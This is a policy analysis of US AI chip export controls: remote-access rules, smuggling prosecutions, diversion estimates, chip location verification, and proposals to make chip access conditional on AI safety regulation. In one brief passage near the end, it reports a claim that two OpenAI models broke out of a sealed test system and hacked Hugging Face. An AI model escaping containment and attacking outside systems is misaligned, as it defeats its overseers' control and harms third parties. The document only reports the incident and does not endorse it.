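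| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for approved entities |
| Most other countries, including Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, Poland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the Philippines | No |

The second row includes the word "generally" because the restored pre-2025 requirement did not cover countries that are also in A:5 or A:6. Israel is in both D:4 and A:6, so the requirement should still not apply to it.

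A "no" in the table means only that the destination does not trigger a licence requirement. A shipment to Poland, for example, still needs a licence if the buyer has a Chinese parent company or if the exporter knows that the data centre will exceed the limit for Chinese customers.

The map leaves obvious alternatives for anyone trying to divert chips. A trading company that can no longer import servers freely into Malaysia could set up in the Philippines. The exporter would have to investigate the unfamiliar buyer but would not need BIS's approval for the sale.

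### Who wrote the rule, and were earlier rentals legal?

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that Commerce was finishing the rule, citing two people familiar with the process. The article suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

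Both accounts could be true, since one department can finish a text that others drafted. Who wrote the rule does not change an exporter's duties, because BIS issued it and will decide on the licences. But officials who did not write the rule now have to explain its provisions on aggregating customers and exempting recommendation systems. If they read those provisions differently than the drafters did, companies could get inconsistent answers.

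The rule also took effect without a prior comment period. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) notes that agencies usually skip this step only when waiting would cause harm. BIS did not need that justification, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the normal procedure.

The dispute over past rentals is more serious. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014 and BIS's later guidance. A company that relied on the government's published interpretation has a good claim to fair warning before the government changes it.

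The opinions dealt with the cloud service, but a licence requirement can also apply to the shipment of the chips that run it. The May guidance covers chips that are "for" a Chinese-headquartered company. If a Malaysian operator bought 5,000 processors to fill one long contract with a Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that the chips were for the tenant from the start. That argument is much weaker for a general cloud service whose Chinese customers arrived later and used whatever machines were free.

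The legal basis for stopping existing services is also less secure than that for licensing new shipments. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that export controls do not clearly cover rented computing power and that the bill of that name would secure BIS's authority. BIS avoids most of the problem by regulating exports and transfers of chips, but there is no new shipment to regulate when a data centre keeps the same processors and tenants. The threat of "future export restrictions" still gives the operator a reason to comply, since it might be unable to buy replacement chips if it ignores the deadline.

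### Is 12 million TPP the right limit?

BIS wrote that the restrictions would undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. The threshold of 12 million TPP is low compared with the computing power needed to train the largest models. A cluster of that size, running for a year at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed, performs about 9.5 × 10^24 operations. It would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, which was the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for a controlled model.

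A company could still train smaller models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million processor-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. The same work would take about five months on 758 H100s. V3 is now two years old, but a company could use that much computing power to train a specialised model or adapt a larger one.

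A Chinese developer might also rent just under 12 million TPP from each of ten unrelated operators. The rule adds together only linked data centres, so the developer would have the equivalent of about 7,500 H100s without any operator exceeding the threshold. Training one large model across ten separate sites would be hard, but running a finished model for customers across them would be much easier. A lower threshold would reduce the computing power available this way, but it would also require licences for more ordinary business. Counting a customer's rentals across all operators would be more precise, but someone would have to collect confidential customer data from competing cloud companies in many countries.

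SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may respond by training models in China and running them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. China's Commerce Ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### The advantage for American cloud companies

The exemption for American companies gives them a head start over local ones in the five newly restricted countries. If a bank in Kuala Lumpur wants to use 1,000 B200s, an American cloud company can import them without waiting for BIS, as long as the exporter files its reports. A Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and cannot promise a delivery date. The bank has a good reason to choose the American company even if the Malaysian one is cheaper and screens its customers just as carefully.

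The security argument for the difference is that US courts can easily reach an American parent's assets and executives, and BIS can demand its records without another government's help. But because the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, a local operator cannot earn it through better security. If BIS instead exempted operators that passed an independent audit, it could treat careful companies equally and still exclude unknown traders, though someone would have to check the audits.

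Chinese companies may also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. A sale within the United States is not an export, so neither part of the November rule applies. US authorities could inspect such a site more easily than one in Malaysia, but the Chinese company would still have the computing power the rule is meant to deny it.

By 5 December 2026, BIS had published answers to frequently asked questions but had not announced any amendment. Comments close on 19 January 2027, which leaves BIS 29 days to make any changes before existing services need their licences.

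## Detecting and punishing diversion

Every form of easier access relies on what companies tell BIS or the exporter about who will receive the chips and where they will stay. If a buyer lies, the chips can reach China before anyone checks.

### How a breach comes to light

The exporter has the first chance to notice diversion because it sees the order, the buyer and the payment. Some buyers in recent cases would have failed a simple check. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never completed a property deal and that prosecutors accuse of buying Nvidia processors for China. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, quotes a US attorney who called another buyer, Hao Global of Texas, a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources".

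These checks are much weaker against an established company that resells its chips later, and they may fail completely if the exporter's own staff are involved. Prosecutors allege that this happened at Super Micro Computer, a large American server maker. US officials have also reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

Shipment records cover far more goods than inspectors can check in person. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so importers there have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs.

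The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it, because countries often record re-exported goods differently and some servers contain no controlled chips. A national total also cannot identify a smuggler, though an individual export filing can, but only if it is accurate. EconoTimes reports that in a Los Angeles case the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid, because shipments to those countries did not need a licence at the time. Since November 2026 most such shipments have needed one, so BIS can examine the buyer before the goods leave.

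In an end-use check, a US export control officer or another official visits the recipient, usually with the host government's cooperation. The visit can show that particular machines were on site that day but not that they stayed there, and a quick look may not even show that they are real. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that inspectors saw non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China, and that people involved in the scheme swapped serial-number labels before a Commerce Department visit. Inspectors get much better evidence by switching on a sample of machines and reading the identifiers stored in the chips than by reading labels.

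Customs officers in the host country can open and hold a crate, which an American official abroad normally cannot do. But they see only goods that cross the border, and they enforce their own country's law. If that law does not restrict the export, they may have no grounds to stop it.

Tips from employees, competitors, banks and journalists can expose things that no inspection would, such as an agreement to lie about the buyer. Some tips are mistaken or malicious, so investigators need documents or hardware to confirm them. Insiders who cooperate after being caught can be even more useful, because they can describe years of earlier shipments.

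### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100-equivalents measure other chips by their speed at 8-bit calculations relative to an H100. The central figure would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

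Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false reports and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling, arriving at about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese grey market by the number of chips each is likely to handle, then adds chips that bypass those sellers. That gave about 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two results, giving more weight to the first.

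Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China depend most on the assumed detection rate. Suppose that 200,000 of the chips in the public allegations reached China. The true total would be 250,000 if investigators and reporters have found 80% of all smuggled chips, and 2 million if they have found 10%. Epoch AI considered detection rates across this range and used a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

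The estimate also depends heavily on two cases. In Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed for about 111,000. Together they make up almost 90% of the total. No court has established either number. Epoch AI treated the cases as separate, but a December 2026 indictment connects them, so the list may count some chips twice.

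Other estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended that work to the end of 2025 and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates do not independently confirm one another, because Epoch AI also borrowed much of its grey-market method from CNAS.

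ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's 660,000 would be just under a quarter of this wider total. All these figures stop at the end of 2025, so they cannot show whether the prosecutions and new rules of 2026 have reduced the flow.

### Guilty pleas in Texas and a sentence in California

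The Hao Global case is the best established because the company's owner admitted the crime. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

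Much less than $160 million of chips reached China in the Hao Global case. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports in *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* that Hsu paid his supplier $53 million and that prosecutors believe about $50 million of chips arrived. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips, or roughly $28,000 each. Dennis's total of $974 million of diverted goods in four prosecutions includes the full $160 million for Hao Global, rather than the about $50 million believed to have arrived.

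On 12 June 2026 a federal judge in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China unlawfully, according to Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*. The sentence may stem from an August 2025 case in which US authorities arrested two Chinese nationals over chip exports by a company in El Monte, near Los Angeles. Bloomberg Government's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025) put the value of those chips at tens of millions of dollars. The maximum sentence for an export-control crime is 20 years.

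### The Super Micro case

Prosecutors allege that three men arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed many of them on to China. The men are Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, the former general manager of its Taiwan business; and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker. According to the indictment, $510 million of servers went to China in April and May 2025 alone. Epoch AI notes that other passages imply most of the servers went there.

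Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November 2026 and must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. He is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while Chang is still at large. Prosecutors still have to prove their case against the other defendants. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese national, Shuwei Sam Shao, to the case. They allege that he used his companies to hide that server orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). The Justice Department said one of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

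### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed began operating in 2023, and by November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion including their servers, according to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, which left about 50,000 unaccounted for.

That gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show where the processors went. Some could have been in storage or in transit, or Megaspeed could have sold them lawfully. Epoch AI's model included the possibility that none had reached China.

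The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. House Democrats have asked whether officials mishandled or halted the inquiry. The Justice Department's public statement alleged no wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials.

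BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, almost a year and a half after the inspection. Suppliers now need a licence to send it US goods, and BIS is likely to refuse. The listing is an administrative decision, not a conviction, and Megaspeed maintains that it obeys export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors. The census could answer the main question if the firm publishes serial numbers that outsiders can compare with import records, but a total alone would be much less convincing.

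### Measuring location by response time

A chip could help to show where it is. A server at a known location sends it an unpredictable number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result. The server checks the signature and measures the time this took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

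Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and a signal must reach the chip and come back, so each millisecond of response time allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. In ordinary optical fibre, the limit is closer to 100. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Johor in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server, while Hainan, in southern China, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. Any reply within 13 milliseconds would rule out Hainan and mainland China.

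A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested, the cable may take an indirect route or the chip may be busy. The server therefore repeats the test and uses the fastest reply. An operator can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it appear closer unless someone has extracted the key and put it in another machine. Several servers can narrow the location further, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

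Bamba Gueye and colleagues tested a similar method on ordinary internet computers in the 2000s and found median errors below 25 kilometres in western Europe and below 100 kilometres in the United States. Nobody was trying to disguise where those computers were, and western Europe has a dense network. The same accuracy could distinguish Malaysia from China but not Singapore from Johor. It might also not be enough in northern Vietnam, where a data centre could be close to the Chinese border.

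Location checks cannot show who is using a chip, so they do nothing about remote rentals. They also fail in a data centre disconnected from the internet for security reasons, unless an inspector brings a trusted server to the site.

Cloud companies and foreign governments have reasons to object to location checks even if the checks work. New firmware can contain flaws that hackers exploit, and a list of all the chips' locations would help an enemy plan an attack. A basic check needs only a signature and a time, but monitoring software may also collect data on how heavily a customer uses its machines. A ministry may not want an American company to hold that information about a national data centre. Some governments also fear that a chip able to report its location could later be shut down remotely. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20,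 which the company denied having.

A narrow design would meet some of these objections. The chip could respond only to location requests, outside experts could inspect the code, and a host government could operate the local server jointly with BIS. A government that rejects all American monitoring would still object.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of verification compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products going abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible, "to the maximum extent practicable", to verify whether a product had been illegally diverted.

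The committee's text leaves the method to Commerce, although news reports often describe the measure as a tracking mandate. The department could require location signals, or only periodic inspections or inventories. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists statements from companies as an option, but these would add little to the promises exporters already collect. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and an operator who knows the date has time to prepare.

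The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

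By 8 December 2026 the House had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on course to pass it within days. It was not yet law, and the final text could differ from the committee's.

Nvidia has software that can estimate a chip's location from the response times of Nvidia's servers. It announced the software in December 2025 as part of an optional monitoring service for data-centre operators, beginning with Blackwell processors. Because installation is optional, a smuggler would leave it off, though an honest operator could use it to reassure a supplier or BIS. If suppliers made it a condition of sale, they would at least have a reason to ask questions when a chip stopped reporting.

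### How much BIS can check

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before. The bureau has fewer than 600 employees, who handle chips along with everything else under the EAR, from machine tools to chemicals. It completed about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2023, a record at the time, and only some of them concerned chips. That year one export control officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

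Nvidia alone sold more than $190 billion of data-centre products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. BIS's entire budget is about 12 cents for every $100 of those sales, although many of the products stayed in the United States and needed no export check. The alleged sales in the Super Micro case were worth more than ten times the budget. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told Congress in February that the government was stepping up its work against chip smuggling.

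More staff would help, but a small inspectorate can achieve a lot with good records. Megaspeed's 136,000 processors would fill about 17,000 servers of eight processors each. At two minutes per server, one person would need 14 working weeks to check them all. Random sampling, as used to check a single data centre's inventory, would be far quicker. If 50,000 of the processors really were missing, an inspector who asked to see ten chosen at random from the import records would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing, provided the records were complete and every site was open to inspection.

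### Penalties for companies

A company that breaks the EAR can face a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose a civil fine of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large company, losing the right to export or receive US goods could cost more than any fine.

Fines are often well below the maximum. Two cases show this, though neither involved AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) fined the German company Bosch $36.2 million for sending $72.4 million of sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence. This was a quarter of the most that BIS could have charged based on the value of the goods. Bosch had reported itself and cooperated, and it agreed to give up profits. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for sending about $1.1 billion of hard drives to Huawei.

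Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a gross profit of 50% to 100%. If BIS caught a quarter of all shipments and always charged twice their value, the average fine across all shipments would be 50% of their value, equal to the lowest of those profits. Shell companies also tend to have no money left to pay fines. Prison is probably a stronger deterrent for the people who run them, although a sentence of a year and a day is modest. Established suppliers have more to lose, so stricter penalties for ignoring warning signs might prevent more diversion than larger fines on shell companies.

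### What Singapore and Malaysia have done

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls as its own law, so its prosecutors have used fraud charges. In February 2025 they charged three men with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in a case over about $390 million of servers. In November 2026 they charged another executive over 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. To convict, prosecutors have to prove that the buyer deceived the supplier, which is different from proving that the chips went to China.

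This distinction also applies to the Megaspeed case. In AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), Prime Minister Lawrence Wong says Singapore is examining whether the company broke Singaporean laws. Police had earlier questioned its former chief executive, Alice Huang, and released her because they found no basis for prosecution. She could still be liable under American law, and the US blacklisting does not prove that anyone committed a crime in Singapore.

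Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports or transships high-performance American AI chips, or moves them through the country, to get a permit and give at least 30 days' notice. This gives Malaysian customs a legal reason to stop a shipment that earlier rules might have let through, but the authorities still depend on exporters to declare the goods correctly. They are now investigating whether hardware that a Megaspeed subsidiary imported later left the country.

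The November 2026 rule increases pressure on both governments by threatening penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. These could include Entity List designations as well as trade restrictions, according to Stan. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for the five countries it has already singled out.

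The threat could persuade a reluctant government to investigate a well-connected company. It could also discourage investigations, because each smuggler that Singapore or Malaysia exposes adds to the public evidence that smuggled chips pass through the country. BIS could reduce that risk by counting prosecutions in a country's favour and by publishing what it expects, such as a permit system, access for inspectors and prompt answers to requests for records.

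## Attaching AI safety conditions to chip access

Nearly all the access terms concern who holds the chips, where they are and who rents them. A data-centre operator could pass every check in the US system, account for all its chips and turn away every Chinese customer, and still use the chips to train a dangerous model and release it untested. Some researchers want to give countries easier access only if they regulate how developers build and release powerful AI. US export law has come closest to this with a control on trained models, which BIS wrote in January 2025, never enforced and deleted in November 2026.

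### The control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, best known for sorting countries into tiers, also covered the weights of the most advanced models. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in the rule's preamble that such models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. A developer would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any foreign country.

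The control applied to "closed" models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. According to Perkins Coie, BIS considered the amount of computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. The threshold was roughly double what the most advanced models of the time had used, so it would not have affected any existing model. A common rule of thumb gives the figure for a language model:

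training operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 training operations, or 38% of the threshold.

Regulators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to particular dangers. One of BIS's examples was a model trained on chemical or biological data, which might help someone produce a weapon. Yet ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took only about 10^24 operations to train, 1% of the threshold. Efficient developers can also get more from the same computation. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 performed about as well as some models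 trained with several times as many operations.

The exception for favoured countries depended on where the recipient was headquartered. Google could have moved a controlled model to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, provided the site met the rule's security standards. It would have needed a licence to give the model's weights to a Malaysian company, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The Malaysian company could still have used the model over the internet.

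BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on controlled chips. If an Indian company had trained a model above the threshold on Nvidia processors in Mumbai, it would have needed a US licence to copy its own weights to a data centre in Brazil. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) called the provision's scope "breathtaking" and doubted that BIS could enforce it. Foreign developers might not have known about the claim or might have ignored it.

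### Why BIS left out open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. The EAR generally do not apply to published technology, and a licence requirement for publishing weights might have conflicted with the US constitution's protection of free speech. BIS also judged that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks", according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. NTIA, another Commerce Department agency, had described those benefits in a report on open models: smaller organisations can take part in AI research, a few large developers have less control of the market, and users can run a model without sharing their data. It also warned of risks to national security and privacy.

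BIS did not control open models, and a hostile government could download the best of them, so BIS had little reason to control weaker closed models. It therefore exempted those models even if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Freshfields' *AI Models, Chips, and Data Centers Targeted* (2025) pointed out that the effective threshold would rise as open models improved. If matching the best open model had taken 4 × 10^26 operations, BIS would have controlled only closed models above that level, so a Chinese company could have loosened the American export control by publishing a strong open model.

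A developer could not avoid the control by adding a lot of private training to an open model, because the resulting model became subject to it if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher.

The US framework for AI diffusion was mainly a rule against theft and proliferation. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the government offered access to those who would accept "certain safety and security mitigations", but most of the detailed conditions concerned security. Developers did not have to test a model for dangerous capabilities before exporting it. The published text (BIS, 2025) did require validated data-centre companies to ensure that nobody used their chips for unlawful surveillance, censorship or abusive genetic collection. Export rules can therefore, in principle,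 govern what a trusted recipient does with its chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the classification for model weights on 19 November 2026 and did not replace it, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS justified its new limits on remote access partly by the danger that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction or spread disinformation. But those limits depend on where the customer is headquartered, so a French or Emirati company can train the same model without any conditions on how it does so.

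### Safety clauses in current agreements

No published US agreement on chip access appears to require a partner to regulate advanced AI development. The UAE's promises to Washington in 2025 were about investment and security, and the July 2026 rule that followed does not require approved companies to test their models.

The private agreement between Microsoft and G42 comes closest to attaching AI safety conditions to chip access, because it covers "responsible AI". Without the full text, outsiders cannot tell whether the phrase refers to testing for catastrophic risks or to ordinary company policies on matters such as bias and privacy.

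The United States has also agreed to cooperate on AI safety research. In a September 2025 technology deal, it and the United Kingdom promised more joint work between their AI testing institutes, and deals with Japan and South Korea the next month had similar provisions. But AI chips do not need a licence simply because they are going to one of these three countries, and the deals do not make chip supplies depend on the research.

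The Bureau of Industry and Security can attach detailed technical conditions to chip sales. Under the terms it set in January 2026 for certain sales to China, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter said. The terms require no corresponding test of the models that the buyer trains on the chips. Individual licences are confidential, so some may contain safety terms that the public has not seen.

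### Chips for Peace

The most developed proposal for such a bargain is *Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee. It suggests that the United States and its democratic allies form a club whose members would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits and keep the most dangerous systems from outsiders. Together, these countries account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The name alludes to "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology.

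Each member would require developers in its territory to meet common standards that address only the risk of a global catastrophe. Developers might have to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Models with such capabilities might need safeguards or tighter limits on their release, and all others would be subject only to the member's own laws. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring the companies that buy the most cloud computing, which would leave most AI businesses alone.

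In return, the countries that gain most from AI would share some of the proceeds. A poorer member could choose subsidised access to models, computing capacity reserved for its own use, help with adapting models to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe wants recipients to help design these benefits from the beginning, because many developing countries feel that similar promises about nuclear technology fell short. The benefits also have to be hard to keep after leaving the club. A country that received a large cluster and a set of model weights could leave with both.

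Members would also use export controls to limit outsiders' access to chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. O'Keefe compares this to CoCom, the Cold War export-control group. He expects allies would eventually want formal procedures to restrain the most powerful members. That would be a big change for the United States, which currently decides alone who gets chips and changes the terms without asking its partners.

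An international organisation would write the standards, but each government would put them into its own law. Experts from the organisation would inspect members, and members would review one another, as countries do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Powerful members would also use their own intelligence services to check compliance. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

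The club could plausibly threaten to expel a country that only buys chips. The threat is much less plausible against the Netherlands, which makes lithography machines, or Taiwan, which fabricates chips, because the club could not easily enforce its export controls without them. O'Keefe's plan also assumes that private companies do most of the development and that governments regulate them in good faith. He acknowledges that a government may regulate a national champion leniently, or develop advanced AI itself and be reluctant to allow inspections.

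### Proposals that ask for something else

In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping country tiers but treating India, Israel and Poland better, cracking down on smuggling and using chips as leverage for "smart deals with geopolitical swing states". Two months later, CNAS (2025) proposed secure data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop either country overtaking the United States in computing power. It also wanted to promote useful AI applications abroad, so that fewer governments would feel they needed their own frontier computing.

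These plans are easier to negotiate than O'Keefe's because they do not depend on common rules for developers, but they would do less to prevent accidents. An American ally with secure data centres and no smuggling could satisfy both plans and still release a model that nobody had tested properly.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, went much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition that would ban training above 10^24 operations and move large groups of chips into monitored facilities. That limit is a hundredth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold and would have ruled out DeepSeek's V3. O'Keefe would start with democracies and perhaps admit China later, whereas this agreement would need China from the start.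 The agreement would remove the problem of an outside rival, but only if both governments gave up an industry they regard as vital.

### What inspectors could check

Safety conditions on the size of a training run are the easiest to verify. Suppose a member has declared 50,000 H100s. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take them about 58 days. If inspectors can confirm that the chips spent most of the past two months serving customers, they can rule out a run of that size on those machines. But a server looks much the same from outside whether it is training a model or answering questions, so inspectors would need usage records they could trust, or hardware that reports on its own work. O'Keefe notes that nobody yet knows how well such hardware would resist a determined government. Undeclared chips would also be a problem. The estimates of smuggling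 into China suggest that hundreds of thousands of processors can go untracked.

A requirement that developers test their models is harder to enforce. Inspectors could read the test reports and repeat some of the tests, but they would need access to the model, which its developer may regard as its most valuable secret. A model that passes may still be dangerous, because tests can miss an ability that someone later brings out with better prompting or more training. Researchers also still lack reliable methods for controlling the behaviour of very capable systems. A club could therefore verify that its members follow a testing procedure long before it could verify that their models are safe.

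### Asking others to accept stricter rules

Washington would struggle to demand that its partners pass safety laws it does not have itself. In August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that federal review of the most advanced models before release would be voluntary and would exempt open-weight models, though officials were considering including them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that Congress should make the review mandatory and include open models. Until Congress does so, the Indian or Brazilian government could reasonably ask why its companies should face a legal duty that OpenAI does not.

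A safety condition applied only to foreign recipients would not address incidents involving American developers' models. Mitchell also reported that, according to OpenAI, two of its leading models had broken out of a sealed test system and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI is on the list of companies that can receive chips in the UAE without a licence.

Some partners already have stricter rules than the United States. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful general-purpose models, including open-weight ones. It presumes that a model is in this class if training took more than 10^25 operations. European governments would probably find O'Keefe's safety standards easier to accept than the US government would.

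In 2025 BIS recognised part of the fairness problem. It let validated data centres sell access to AI models and said it would prohibit such sales only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. But it limited training in middle-tier countries without limiting it in the United States.

### What membership would be worth

O'Keefe's bargain works only if countries cannot get chips as easily without it, and as of December 2026 most of them can. Buyers in Germany, India or Poland generally need no licence, so a promise of easier access would offer them little. Even for China, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed some chip sales case by case since January.

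Washington could give countries an incentive to adopt safety laws by taking access away. Under the November rule, the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five that now need licences, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. But that power is meant for countries with a high risk of chips being diverted. If Commerce used it to make a close ally adopt safety laws, the ally would have good reason to invest in alternatives to American chips. Carnegie warned that excessive control would cut American companies off from major foreign markets.

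The United States has more bargaining power where licences are still required. Saudi Arabia's Humain needs approval for future purchases, and G42 has to secure its access again by April 2027. BIS could ask either company to test its largest models and share the results. This would show whether safety conditions are practical before anyone tried to write a treaty, though it would be far short of an international club.

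Open-weight models also weaken the incentive. A country outside the club could download K3, a Chinese open-weight model, without anyone's permission. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported in August 2026 that people strongly suspected K3's developer of large-scale "distillation", training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If that is right, outsiders can get some of the benefits of American computing power without the chips. The industry would not readily help to restrict open models either. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM signed an open letter defending them, partly on grounds of national sovereignty.

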